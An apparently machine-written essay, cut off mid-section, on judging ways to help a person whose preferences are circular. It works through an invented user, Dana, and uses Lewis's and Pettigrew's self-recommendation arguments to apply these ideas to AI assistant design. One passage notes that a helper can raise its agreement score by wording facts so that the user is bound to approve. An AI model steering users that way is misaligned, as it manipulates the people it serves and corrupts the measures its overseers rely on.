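# Circular Standards in Judging Ways to Help People with Incoherent Preferences

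## Helping someone whose preferences do not fit together

Welfare economics studies whether a policy, product or advice leaves people better off. Its usual test is preference satisfaction, which counts help as successful if the person ended up with something they prefer to what they would otherwise have had. Some philosophers of well-being use versions of the same test, and so do many of the engineers who train AI systems to act on a user's behalf. The test works when a person's preferences form one consistent ranking. Often they do not, and a helper then needs another approach, such as asking the person, going by what the person enjoys, or leaving the choice open. It is hard to say which of these is best, partly because each tends to look best by its own standard of success.

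### Coherent preferences and utility functions

Coherent preferences rank all the options without cycles, and the ranking doesn't change when someone describes the same options differently. The two main conditions are completeness and transitivity. Completeness means that for any two options, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent. Transitivity means that someone who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, also likes A at least as much as C.

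A utility function is a numerical scale that gives the higher number to the preferred option in every pair. The Columbia University lecture notes *Choice, Preferences and Utility* give a basic theorem that, for a finite set of options, a person has a utility function if and only if their preferences are complete and transitive. Only the order of the numbers matters, so if someone prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, then 3, 2, 1 is a utility function for them and so is 100, 7, 0. The numbers don't measure pleasure, although "utility" once had that meaning. Economists dropped it in the early twentieth century because they had no accurate way to measure pleasure, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006).

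In principle, a helper who knows a person's utility function can easily choose for them by picking the available option with the highest utility. Anyone can later check the result by comparing its utility with that of what would have happened otherwise. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2023), in *Inferring Welfare from Observed Choices*, describe this as the standard approach in welfare economics, where the economist assumes that choices reveal a complete and transitive ranking and treats the function that represents it as the person's welfare. Without such a ranking, "more of what they prefer" has no definite meaning, because what counts as more depends on which of the person's choices one consults.

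The best-known evidence against the assumption comes from a classroom questionnaire. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual Asian disease that would kill 600 people if nobody acted. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and a programme with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% took the sure option. A separate group of 155 chose between the same programmes described by deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die for certain, which is the same outcome as saving 200. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22% of this group took the sure option.

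Because different people answered the two versions, the experiment did not show any one person reversing. But if the two groups were alike, at least half of their members (72% minus 22%, allowing for sampling error) would have picked the sure programme under one wording and the gamble under the other. It is also fair to object that the question was hypothetical, although Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians, and some of the other inconsistencies they studied remained when they paid people real money.

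Economists and psychologists have many examples of such context-dependent choice, in which people choose differently between the same options because of wording, timing, mood or another feature of the situation. An adviser to one of those students would have two clear but conflicting answers about what the student prefers, and could not decide between them from the answers alone.

### Dana's evenings

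Dana, an invented person, wants help planning her evenings. She might practise the piano, watch a series or phone a friend. Asked in the morning about the evening ahead, she picks the piano over the series. In the evening, she picks the series over phoning a friend. When someone offers her a choice between phoning a friend and practising the piano, she picks phoning a friend.

Suppose some utility function u fits all three choices. Then:

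- u(piano) > u(series)
- u(series) > u(friend)
- u(friend) > u(piano)

The top two lines together give u(piano) > u(friend), but the bottom line gives u(friend) > u(piano). No numbers can satisfy both, so Dana has no utility function over these three options.

Dana's choices run in a circle, so the usual test of help counts each step around the circle as a success. Suppose the plan for tonight is the series. The helper switches it to piano, which Dana prefers, then to the phone call, which she prefers to piano, and then back to the series, which she prefers to the phone call. The test counts three improvements, but Dana is back where she started. Philosophers call the version of this that involves money the money pump. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a stamp collector with circular preferences pays ten cents for each swap, and after six swaps she has her original stamp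 and is sixty cents poorer. People usually tell this story to show that circular preferences are irrational. It assumes that she keeps paying however many swaps she has already made, but a real collector would probably stop by the second time around the circle.

Dana may be confused and need to sort out her preferences first, but circular preferences can also come from sensible reasons when a different reason decides each pair. She might prefer practising the piano to watching television because it is more worthwhile, watching television to talking to a friend because it is less tiring, and talking to a friend to practising the piano because it is more sociable. Together, these reasons don't produce a ranking of the three activities.

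A more serious reply is that Dana has two utility functions, one for the morning and one for the evening, which does fit her choices. If she was offered the friend or the piano in the evening, her evening ranking puts the series above the friend and the friend above the piano, while her morning ranking puts the piano above the series. Neither ranking is circular, but both are about the same evening, and they disagree about whether the piano or the series is better. If the offer came in the morning instead, her morning ranking puts the friend first, while her evening ranking still puts the series above the friend. Either way, the helper has two utility functions and no instruction about which to use.

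The helper might be able to discard one of Dana's answers if it only reflects the context, which Lecouteux and Mitrouchev define as a set of features that influence a choice without affecting how good the options are for the person, such as the order in which they are listed. If time of day is such a feature for Dana, at least one of her answers is noise. But if she is tired in the evening, and piano practice is worse for a tired person, then the hour affects how well her evening goes. Dana's choices alone don't settle which is true, so someone has to decide. On Lecouteux and Mitrouchev's account, the economist decides, and may disagree with the person concerned. Economists have several principles for inferring welfare from choices, but Lecouteux and Mitrouchev report that there is no consensus on which to apply when the choices are inconsistent.

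### What a helper can do, and how to judge the result

A fallback strategy is a rule that a helper follows when the person has no utility function to serve. Three of them matter here.

A helper that follows *asking* tells Dana that she chose the piano this morning but tends to choose the series at night. It adds any facts that might be relevant (she has a lesson on Thursday, the friend has rung twice), asks her what to do, and does what she says.

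A helper that follows *tracking enjoyment* plans according to revealed enjoyment, meaning enjoyment inferred from signals such as ratings, time spent or return visits. It gives less weight to what Dana says she wants and plans more of whatever scores well. If Dana gives her phone calls five stars and her piano practice three, the helper plans more phone calls.

A helper that follows *deferring to choice* keeps Dana's evening free, the piano tuned and the series ready, finds out when the friend is at home, and then lets Dana do as she likes. It makes no plan in the usual sense, and it accepts that she may choose something different every night.

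A success criterion is a separate standard for deciding afterwards whether the help succeeded, and there are again three. Under *informed agreement*, the help succeeded if Dana would endorse it knowing the relevant facts. Under *satisfaction*, it succeeded to the extent that her evenings went well hour by hour as she lived them. Under *opportunity*, it succeeded to the extent that it widened her range of options, whatever she then chose.

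The same evening can succeed by one of these criteria and fail by another. Suppose the helper queues up the series and Dana enjoys four episodes, but the next day, with her piano lesson coming up, she wishes the helper hadn't done it. The evening succeeded by satisfaction and failed by informed agreement. Whether it succeeded by opportunity depends on whether the piano and the phone call were also open to her, regardless of what she watched. Or suppose the helper locks the television on weeknights, and Dana has duller evenings but is glad of the lock when she thinks it over. The help then succeeds by informed agreement but fails by satisfaction and opportunity.

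Each strategy has an obvious match among the criteria, so the two are easy to confuse. A strategy is what the helper does, and a criterion is how one judges the result. Moral philosophers make the same distinction between a decision procedure and a criterion of rightness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its consequences, uses the example of an investor. The criterion of a good investment is its total return, but an investor who tries to pick the stocks with the highest return may well do worse than one who buys an index fund and forgets about it. Total return is still the right criterion, and the investor uses it to find out that aiming at it directly works badly.

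The same could easily happen with Dana. Suppose satisfaction is the right criterion. A helper that tracks her enjoyment by counting hours will find that she spends by far the most time on the series, perhaps only because the next episode starts by itself, and it will fill her week with evenings she hardly enjoys. Asking her might have produced better evenings, in which case someone who cares only about how her evenings feel should want a helper that asks. Conversely, Dana may find nightly questions about her priorities exhausting and, knowing that, endorse a helper that leaves her alone. So any strategy can go with any criterion, which makes nine combinations, and the failure of one strategy is no evidence against the criterion that resembles it.

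### Why designers of AI assistants face this

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) defines an advanced assistant as an artificial agent that plans and carries out sequences of actions for a user, in line with the user's expectations. It lists personal planning among the uses of such assistants, so Dana's request about evenings is fairly typical.

The standard way of training such systems assumes a utility function. People compare pairs of answers, and the developer fits a single numerical reward to the comparisons, so that a bigger gap in reward means a more lopsided choice. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, work through a circle of three answers in which each beats the next two times out of three. Matching those odds would require a reward gap of log 2 at every step, or 3 log 2 in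 total, but the gaps around a closed loop always add up to zero. Their circle comes from pooling many people's judgments, but the arithmetic would be the same for Dana alone. The best fit gives all three options the same reward, as if she were indifferent among them.

Engineers can build models without this limit. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a model that scores pairs of answers directly, so it can represent circular preferences. Such a model can describe Dana's preferences accurately, but how to help her is still an open question. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue more generally in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that it is unclear what serving a person's preferences means once those preferences change or conflict across contexts.

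Each source of further evidence has its own problems. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) models a platform that tries to benefit its users but sees only their engagement, and some users in the model get very little out of long sessions. Asking people what they want can also mislead. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) had 50 people make 750 choices between pairs of emails, picking the one they would rather have an AI draft. Afterwards the participants ranked urgency as the most important factor, but it had no correlation with their choices, while the effort of writing the email had a strong one. The average ranks for urgency and effort were close, 2.06 and 2.18, so people were less wrong about themselves than the title suggests. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review decades of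 research in which people partly form their preferences while answering questions about them, so a helper who asks Dana what she wants may influence what she wants.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* commits the company to optimising for user benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that does the user no good. Anthropic wants its Claude models to be "genuinely helpful", by which it means benefiting the people they work with. Few would object to either aim, but what counts as a benefit is in dispute. If Dana would endorse one plan, enjoy another and have the most freedom under a third, there is a case for saying that each benefits Dana. The stated aims therefore don't settle which criterion to use when comparing the strategies.

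## Why a strategy tends to win by its own criterion

If nobody's stated aims settle which strategy is best, Dana could compare the strategies by spending a month with a helper that asks, a month with one that tracks her enjoyment and a month with one that defers to her choices. The result may depend on what someone chooses to measure, though, because each strategy is very hard to beat on some measure.

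### The argument

Let A be the set of plans a helper could make for an evening, and let c(a) be how well plan a does by some criterion c. Suppose the helper estimates c for every plan and always picks the plan with the highest estimate. Call that plan a*. If the estimates are accurate, then

c(a*) ≥ c(b) for every plan b in A.

A rival helper must also choose from A, so it can tie on c but can't do better. If both helpers also require the same time and effort from Dana, subtracting that burden from each score doesn't change the comparison.

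Much the same holds under uncertainty. The helper may not know which plans will be available (the friend might be away) or how an evening will turn out. If it has the right probabilities and picks the plan with the highest expected score each time, it does at least as well as the rival on every kind of evening, and therefore on average. Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek (2025), in *Choosing How to Choose*, prove a theorem of this form about expected utility theory, on which a rational person chooses the option with the highest probability-weighted average utility. If someone doesn't yet know which decisions they will face, and judges ways of choosing by expected utility, no way of choosing does better by that standard than maximising expected utility each time.

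The argument holds whatever c is. A helper that picks whichever plan gets Dana to walk the most steps will win on steps, but that doesn't show that choosing plans by step count is the best way to help her with her evenings. A result is evidence for a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false, and the win on steps was certain either way. Likewise, if a helper is sure to win on satisfaction whether or not it is the best helper for Dana, its win is no evidence that it is the best.

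None of the three fallback strategies fits the description exactly. A helper that asks Dana doesn't calculate anything, but the answer she gives with the facts in front of her is a good guess at what she would endorse. Star ratings and hours give a rougher guess at how her evenings feel. A helper that defers hardly needs to guess, since it can count the options.

### Dana's scores

The scores below are imaginary. Informed agreement is a share of evenings, satisfaction is an average rating, and the last column counts the options Dana still has when the evening begins. The fixed default is a helper that sets up the same plan every night.

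| Strategy | Informed agreement | Satisfaction (out of 10) | Options left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking | 80% | 6.0 | 2 |
| Tracking enjoyment | 50% | 7.5 | 1 |
| Deferring to choice | 60% | 5.5 | 5 |
| Fixed default | 40% | 5.0 | 1 |

Asking, tracking enjoyment and deferring each rank first in exactly one column, the one whose criterion resembles the strategy. A researcher who reports only informed agreement will recommend asking, and one who reports only ratings will recommend tracking enjoyment, even though both report accurate numbers.

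The three winners were predictable, but the rest of the table was not. Asking gives Dana better evenings than deferring does, 6.0 against 5.5, and since neither strategy aims at satisfaction, that difference is a finding about the strategies. The size of a win is also informative. The argument guarantees that an accurate tracker of enjoyment will score at least as high as asking on satisfaction, but its lead could have been 0.1 instead of 1.5. Someone who already cares most about satisfaction can use the table to see how much they would give up by choosing a helper that asks, but not to decide whether satisfaction should matter most.

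A blog post, *Separating the whack from the chaff in critiques of decision theory* (2025), goes further, arguing that people who think it impossible to define a ground truth shouldn't try to evaluate decisions at all. Dana's case isn't quite that bad, because each column can have a true answer even though there is no agreement about which column matters. It still makes sense to compare the strategies within a column, as long as whoever does so names the column.

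### Where the circle comes from

So far the scores have been genuine measurements, but a strategy can also score best in its own column for worse reasons. Lipton (2000), in *Tracking Track Records*, offers a test for telling these cases apart. Roughly, an inference is strong if you would not have made it had the conclusion been false. In his example of an inference that fails, someone trusts an instrument because its past readings were accurate, but believes those readings were accurate only because they trust the instrument. Lipton calls this self-certification and considers it worthless. If someone has checked the old readings in another way, the argument is good, because the check would have exposed a faulty instrument.

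The worst case is when the strategy's own output defines the criterion. Suppose a designer defines informed agreement as whatever Dana answers when the helper gives her the facts and asks. A helper that asks and then does what she says will score 100%, however badly the evenings go. Any strategy, even the fixed default, can get a perfect score this way if c(a) is defined as 1 when a is the plan the strategy picks and 0 otherwise. This circularity is vicious because no possible evening could count against the strategy, so more data won't help. The designer needs a definition that allows Dana to say yes on Tuesday night and be wrong about what she would endorse.

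Using the same signal to steer the helper and to score it is also vicious, but easier to fix. Suppose Dana would enjoy three plans equally, at 6 out of 10, but each of her ratings is equally likely to be one point too high or one point too low. The tracking helper picks the plan with the highest rating. All three ratings are too low only one time in eight, so the highest is 7 seven times in eight and 5 otherwise, which averages 6.75. A helper that picks at random averages 6.0. The tracking helper appears to be 0.75 points better, but Dana enjoys her evenings equally with either. On fresh ratings that played no part in the choice, both helpers average 6.0. Deferring has a similar problem when a helper counts the options on a list it drew up itself, whether or not Dana knows about them.

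The circularity is milder when one value judgement justifies both the strategy and the criterion. A designer might believe that what matters in a life is whether the person can stand by it on reflection, so she builds a helper that asks and judges it by informed agreement. Suppose she tests it carefully, by having an interviewer who doesn't know which helper Dana had go through Dana's evenings with her a week later. The helper could fail this test, so the circle isn't vicious. But the result gives someone who thinks enjoyment matters more no reason to change their mind, because they reject the belief that led the designer to choose the test.

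Lipton finds a similar weakness in the "miracle argument", the claim that successful scientific theories must be true because their success would otherwise be a miracle. He thinks the argument may avoid vicious circularity but still add nothing to the evidence scientists already had. In defending the use of induction to support induction, he also points out that an argument can be worthless against a sceptic but have some value for people who accept its method. The designer's interviews have that sort of value because they can show her, and anyone who shares her view, whether the helper does what she built it to do.

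### When a strategy loses by its own criterion

The guarantee depends on accurate estimates, equal costs, and a person whose reactions stay the same whatever the helper does. Real helpers can't be sure of any of these, so a strategy only tends to win by its own criterion.

Errors in the estimates are the most obvious problem. If no estimate is off by more than e, the helper's pick can be at most 2e worse than the best plan. The worst case occurs when the estimates overrate the pick by e and underrate the best plan by e. With errors of up to half a point on Dana's ten-point scale, the helper loses at most one point. That is tolerable, but a signal such as hours watched could be off by much more than half a point.

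The helper may also change the person who does the scoring. Suppose that Dana enjoys the series at 6 every night, and that she enjoys the piano at 7 if she practised the night before but only at 5 if she didn't. If she hasn't played for a while, a helper that tracks her enjoyment compares 6 with 5 and chooses the series. The numbers are the same the next night, so it chooses the series again, and her week averages 6.0. A helper that puts her at the piano every night, for reasons unrelated to enjoyment, gives her one evening at 5 and six at 7, an average of 6.7. The tracking helper produced less satisfaction even though it had accurate estimates for each night and the same plans to choose from. It would have done equally well if it had compared whole weeks, since the best week it could plan is piano every night. Pettigrew and colleagues attach a corresponding condition to their theorem, which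 holds only if the state of the world is independent of the act chosen.

The way a helper presents a choice can change the score. Keys and Schwartz (2007) quote Kahneman and Tversky's remark that in some cases the framing of a decision affects the later experience as well as the decision. They give the example of a newly tenured academic at an expensive restaurant, reading a menu of more than a dozen main courses that each sound better than the last. If a helper lists everything Dana would miss by phoning her friend, she may enjoy the call less than if she had just called. A helper can also raise its score by wording the facts so that Dana is bound to approve. It will then win on agreement more easily, but the win will be worth less.

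Using a strategy can also take effort. Sunstein (2023), in *Second-Order Decisions*, describes how people and institutions adopt rules and presumptions to avoid the burden of deciding each case on its merits, and to reduce the risk of getting it wrong. Asking puts much of that burden back on Dana. Suppose the table's 80% for asking leaves out the trouble of the questions, and that on 25 of every 100 evenings she would have endorsed the plan but, all things considered, wishes the helper hadn't asked. Asking then falls to 55% on informed agreement, and deferring scores highest, at 60%. How often this sort of thing happens in practice is an empirical question, and there are real cases for all three strategies.

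### Lewis's consumer magazines

David Lewis describes a purer form of this problem in *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971). An inductive method is a systematic way of using evidence to decide how strongly to believe things. One can use such a method to estimate anything, including the accuracy of various inductive methods, but the estimate depends on which method one uses. Lewis compares this to consumer magazines that rank consumer magazines. A reader would have to decide which magazine to believe before using the rankings to choose one.

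In Lewis's terms, a method recommends another if, by its estimate, no rival is more accurate, and a method that recommends itself is immodest. Immodesty alone is no reason to trust a method. Lewis illustrates this with an example from the philosopher S. F. Barker, in which a fortune-teller investigates whether crystal gazing is reliable by looking into her crystal ball, where she sees the answer "Yes." But someone who trusts a method that is not immodest should also trust its estimate that a rival is more accurate, and so should switch to the rival. If the rival isn't immodest either, they should switch again. Lewis concludes that immodesty is necessary but not sufficient for stable trust.

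Elga (2010), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, imagines that *Consumer Reports* has rated itself the best consumer magazine for twenty-eight years running. A reader complains that the editors rate toasters and cars rigorously but make an exception for their own magazine. On Lewis's argument, the editors had little choice, because putting another magazine first would have meant advising readers to prefer its rankings to their own. The top rating is therefore equally poor evidence of bias and of the magazine's quality.

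Lewis then tries the requirement on a family of methods that Rudolf Carnap had studied. Each method estimates how common something is by adding λ imaginary cases, spread evenly over the possible kinds, to the cases actually observed. A larger λ means more caution. Suppose Dana has tried one evening of piano and enjoyed it. With two kinds of evening, enjoyed and not enjoyed, the estimated chance that she will enjoy the next one is

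(1 + λ/2) / (1 + λ),

which is 2/3 if λ is 2, and 1 if λ is 0. Lewis proves that, given a sample and Carnap's measure of accuracy, which is based on squared errors, exactly one method in the family is immodest. When the observed cases are all alike, or there are none, it is the one with λ = 0. So after a single good evening, the only method that passes is the one that makes Dana certain of the next.

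Lewis thought it plainly unreasonable to adopt that method. He kept the requirement of immodesty and preferred to fault the measure of accuracy. To do so, he had to judge, independently of the test, that nobody should be certain after one case. Because the test checks methods under a given measure, it couldn't settle which measure to use.

This matters more for Dana than it did for Lewis. His magazines' rankings all estimate the same thing, so they differ over the facts. People could agree on every number in Dana's table and still recommend different helpers. Lipton mentions that the Apollo spacecraft carried three identical computers, and that if one gave a different answer, the system followed the two that agreed. This makes sense when all three are working on the same calculation. The three columns of Dana's table measure different things, so a disagreement between them doesn't show that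 any of them is faulty.

Immodesty also doesn't require anyone to be confident that their standard is the right one. Christensen (2026), in *Thoroughly Modest Believing*, stresses that Lewis's condition concerns expected accuracy. He describes a student who thinks the way she forms beliefs is probably irrational, but still expects it to give her more accurate beliefs than the alternative. Christensen argues that appeals to accuracy can't ultimately justify believing in this way, although he thinks it can be rational for other reasons. His distinction between expected accuracy and rationality is still useful here, because a designer can similarly be sure that tracking Dana's enjoyment will score highest on satisfaction and seriously doubt whether satisfaction is what matters.

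### Pettigrew's test for decision theories

Pettigrew (2023), in *On choosing how to choose*, applies a similar test to theories of rational choice. People usually argue for such theories from intuitions about particular cases, and those arguments tend to end in stalemate. It would be better to judge the theories by their results, but a theory may do well in some situations and badly in others, and the theories themselves disagree about how to weigh the two. Pettigrew therefore uses each theory to judge all of them, including itself. A theory is self-recommending if its own standard permits choosing it, and self-undermining if it doesn't.

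Expected utility theory passes, by much the same argument as the one that opened this section. Several theories that make more room for caution fail, as an example from Pettigrew and colleagues shows. A company has a 1 in 11 chance of going bust. A safe investment pays £1 million whatever happens, and a risky one pays £5 million unless the company goes bust, in which case it pays nothing. Suppose an investor offered this choice would take the risk. Now suppose she must instruct her stockbroker in advance. There is an 11% chance that the choice will come up, and otherwise she gets £1 million. Telling the broker to play safe guarantees her £1 million, while telling the broker to take the risk gives her a 1% chance of getting nothing. Many people care enough about certainty to give the safe instruction. A theory that permits both preferences leaves her wanting the broker to choose differently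 from how she would choose herself. This conflict can't arise for someone who maximises expected utility, because the 89% chance of £1 million is the same under both instructions and cancels out.

Delegation is a good way to think about the test. Pettigrew's lecture handout *Choosing from a point of view* (2025) describes the strongest kind of self-recommendation as being happy to let anyone who uses your theory choose for you.

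Pettigrew agrees with Lewis that passing isn't enough. The theory that every option is permissible passes, because it permits choosing itself. So does maximin, the rule of picking the option whose worst outcome is best. Whichever theory a person adopts, they might face a decision in which every option could yield nothing. The worst outcome is therefore the same for every theory, so maximin permits choosing any of them, including itself. Yet maximin also allows someone to take an option that pays 0 or ½ when another pays 0 or 1 in the same circumstances.

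### Whether failure counts against a method

How much it matters that a method passes by its own criterion depends, as Lewis put it, on the competition. If few methods can recommend themselves, passing counts in a method's favor. In Dana's table, asking, tracking enjoyment and deferring each pass by their own criterion, so the test rules out none of them. Even the fixed default would pass if it were judged by predictability.

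When a strategy fails by its own criterion, it is harder to say what that shows. Suppose the helper gives Dana all the facts about how her evenings have gone and asks whether she wants it to keep asking her every night. She says no, she would rather it learned from her ratings. Lewis's reasoning implies that a helper that trusts her answers should trust this one and stop. That counts against asking her every night, but not against informed agreement as a criterion, since informed agreement is the reason for stopping.

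Philosophers disagree about whether self-defeat refutes a theory. Many in ethics, decision theory and political philosophy assume that it is sufficient grounds for rejecting one, but Fullhart argues in *Embracing self-defeat in normative theory* that it isn't. Derek Parfit held that a moral theory isn't necessarily flawed if it is only indirectly self-defeating, which means roughly that people achieve its aims less well by trying to achieve them. *On Indirectly Self-defeating Moral Theories* (2008) argues against him. Dana's designer doesn't need to settle this dispute, because rejecting a strategy that fails by a criterion doesn't require rejecting the criterion.

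Pettigrew and colleagues also consider an objection that fits real helpers well. It might be wrong to use a correct theory if doing so is very burdensome, tends to go wrong or is beyond anyone's ability. They reply that the theories they criticise fail even when people use them perfectly and with no burden. Asking is different, because under ideal conditions a helper that picks the plan with the most informed agreement can't lose on informed agreement. When it does lose, the cause must be practical: a wrong estimate, an effect on Dana or the burden of the questions. Sometimes the designer can fix the problem, for instance by asking once a week, and then the failure counts only against the version Dana tried.

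There may also be settings where a method doesn't need to recommend itself. Daoust's *Should Agents Be Immodest?* argues that people with limited abilities who work together, as jurors do, may be permitted not to rank their own standards among the best available. Something similar might hold if Dana had several advisers and each noticed things the others missed. The argument wouldn't apply to a single helper that plans all her evenings, because no other adviser would make up for its weaknesses.

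For that helper, losing on its own criterion is much more informative than winning, because it was likely to win whether or not it was a good helper for Dana. If the trouble of answering questions lowers asking's score to 55% and nothing can be done about it, asking no longer ranks first in any column of the table. Anyone who still recommends it will need a reason other than informed agreement.

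## The case for asking, judged by informed agreement

A helper that asks is likely to do well on informed agreement whether or not it is the best helper for Dana, so the case for asking needs other support. One reason to ask is that Dana has authority over her own good. The evenings are hers, and if she and a helper disagree about what makes one go well, the helper needs a special reason to overrule her. Another is that she knows things a log of her behavior doesn't show. Tuesday's log shows that she watched the series, but not whether she needed the rest or was avoiding a difficult piece. Those explanations call for different plans on Wednesday, and she can tell the helper which is right.

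### Informed preferences

Philosophers usually divide theories of welfare into three families. Mental state theories hold that people are well off to the extent that they have certain experiences, such as pleasure. Objective list theories hold that goods such as health and friendship make a life better whether or not the person wants or enjoys them. Preference satisfaction theories hold that people are well off to the extent that they get what they prefer. *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (Fumagalli 2025) defends a version of the third kind in which only informed preferences count, meaning those a person can form from accurate information and considered judgement about her options and circumstances.

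Dana's actual preferences, the ones she has when she chooses, are circular and may rest on mistakes. Her ideal preferences are the ones she would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities, but someone with those advantages would be so unlike Dana that it is unclear why that person's wishes should settle what is good for her. It helps a little to ask what the ideal Dana would want for the actual Dana, since the ideal Dana might have no use for piano practice herself and still want the actual Dana to get some. But Fumagalli considers the ideal standard untenable and defends the more modest one, which treats information and consistency as matters of degree, so that partly informed and partly inconsistent preferences can still count. How much a person needs to know may depend on the choice, and Dana presumably needs to know less to choose an evening's television than to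 choose an operation.

This standard suits a helper that asks, because a real person can report her informed preferences, at least roughly, once someone has told her the facts, whereas nobody can interview the ideal Dana.

One can accept informed agreement as a criterion without accepting Fumagalli's theory. If people try to benefit themselves and are good judges of how to do it, their preferences are reliable evidence of what is good for them, whatever welfare turns out to be. Fumagalli thinks this "evidential account" has a narrow range, because its conditions often fail and are hard to check without some theory of welfare. The two views differ if Dana is well informed but a poor judge of her own good. Her answer would then be weak evidence of what is good for her, but on Fumagalli's theory getting what she prefers could still be part of her welfare.

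Either way, the helper has to get an informed preference from someone whose choices form a circle. Fumagalli points to a method from the economists Bernheim and Rangel, who count one option as clearly better than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. By that test, every step around Dana's circle is a clear improvement. A helper can break the circle by asking which she would pick if all three options were available, a choice she hasn't faced yet. Suppose she says the piano. She has now chosen the piano when she could have phoned her friend, so phoning is no longer clearly better than the piano. The piano is still clearly better than the series, and the series is still clearly better than phoning, so the piano is the only option with nothing clearly better than it.

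If she answers "the piano" in the morning and "the series" in the evening, the piano is no longer clearly better than the series either. Only the series' clear advantage over phoning remains. The helper can rule out the phone call but has no basis for choosing between the piano and the series.

Facts can narrow the options further. Bernheim disregards a choice if the person misunderstood the options despite having the information to understand them, and would otherwise have chosen differently. If Dana answered "the series" only because she had forgotten that her lesson was on Thursday, although it was in her calendar, that answer is disregarded and the piano ranks first again. People also seem to care about this kind of consistency. Fumagalli cites experiments in which people were willing to revise circular choices once they noticed the circle, a chance Dana doesn't get from a helper that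 only watches her.

### When a question is worth its cost

Asking about everything would wear Dana out. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, propose a way for an AI assistant to decide when to ask, which they call REVOIR. The assistant uses a language model to list several things the user might want, gives each a weight, and estimates how well each possible action would serve each of them. It then simulates the user's possible answers to a question and works out how well it could act after hearing them. In outline, it compares

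V(ask) = expected value of acting after the answer − cost of asking and answering

V(act) = expected value of acting now,

and asks only if V(ask) is higher.

Suppose Dana tells her helper only that she'd like a good evening. The helper thinks there is a 60% chance that she mainly needs rest and a 40% chance that she mainly wants to be ready for her lesson. Its estimates of how fully she would endorse each plan, out of 10, are:

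| Plan | If she needs rest | If she wants to be ready |
|---|---|---|
| Series | 10 | 2 |
| Piano | 4 | 10 |

If it acts now, the series is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8 and the piano is worth 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 10 = 6.4, so it should put on the series. If it asks first and she answers correctly, it can get 10 either way. If the bother of being asked takes away 1 point, asking is worth 9, which is more than the 6.8 from acting now.

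The answer changes when the helper is more confident about what Dana wants. If q is the chance that she wants to be ready for the lesson, putting on the series is worth 10 − 8q, which is less than the 9 from asking only when q is more than 1/8. So a helper that is at least seven-eighths sure that Dana needs rest should put on the series without asking.

People can be wrong about what they want, as the participants in the study of AI-drafted emails were about urgency. Suppose Dana's answer is wrong one time in four, whichever answer is true. Following it then gives an average of 8.3, or 7.3 after subtracting a point for asking. Asking is still better, but only by half a point.

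In this calculation, a question has value only if some answer to it would change the plan. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, use the example of someone who requests a picture of a family having breakfast. An assistant could ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of. If the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the question about the table is probably better.

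REVOIR also allows for corrections, which can make acting first better than asking. Suppose the helper puts on the series, and Dana says so if she wanted the piano, losing 1 point for the correction. Acting first is then worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 9 = 9.6, more than the 9 from asking. But if she objects to the wrong plan only half the time, acting first is worth only 8.2, and the helper should ask.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on cooking tasks in a simulated household, where users had hidden preferences such as non-dairy milk. After learning from some example users, it satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences. An assistant that other researchers had trained for the task satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also did about 6 percentage points better than an assistant that always asked. The users in these tests were language models, but Pranav M R and colleagues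 found something similar with real people. They trained an assistant to ask about the missing details that mattered most, and had 76 people use AI image generation to match reference pictures over 456 sessions. With the training, people got closer matches in less time and answered fewer questions.

These results favor asking, and they don't depend on anyone's approval, because the experimenters fixed the hidden preferences and the reference pictures in advance and so knew the right answer. Dana's helper may have no right answer to aim for. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that, ignoring the burden of asking, a question doesn't make the expected outcome worse, but their proof assumes that the question changes only what the assistant knows, not how good each action is. That assumption may not hold for Dana, who might have had no main priority for the evening until the helper asked for one.

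A helper that asks can score high on informed agreement in two ways. It can find the plan Dana would endorse, or its question can lead her to settle on a plan she then endorses. Her endorsement is sincere in both cases, and the interviewer who calls a week later will count both.

### "Better off, as judged by themselves"

Economists have argued at length about endorsements of the second kind, mostly when discussing nudges. A nudge steers people's choices without forbidding any option or changing the incentives much, as when an employer enrols new staff in a pension plan and lets them opt out. In *Nudge* (2008), Thaler and Sunstein write that nudges should make people "better off, as judged by themselves". The economist Robert Sugden objected that they switch between two meanings of the phrase. Sometimes it refers to the judgment of people who admit to a self-control problem, and sometimes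 to what people would prefer if they made no errors, whatever they think now. Sunstein replied in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (2017) by sorting the cases into categories.

Some cases are easy. Luke wants to take his heart medication but forgets, and he is glad when his doctor sends him reminders. Ted wishes he had never started smoking, and graphic pictures on the cigarette packet finally get him to quit. Both men wanted the result beforehand and approve of it afterwards, and Sugden accepts that the criterion works in cases like these.

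Sunstein and Sugden disagree about how common Ted's problem is. Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any issue of self-control, and 70% said they did. Sugden answered that "any issue" is a very low bar, and that a question beginning "Many people believe" nudges people towards saying yes. He would prefer to count how many people use devices that restrict them, and mentions a British betting firm that let customers lock themselves out of their accounts. Customers locked about 3,000 accounts a week, out of 2.7 million online users. These figures don't settle the question either, since plenty of gamblers have no problem and some who do would rather not be locked out.

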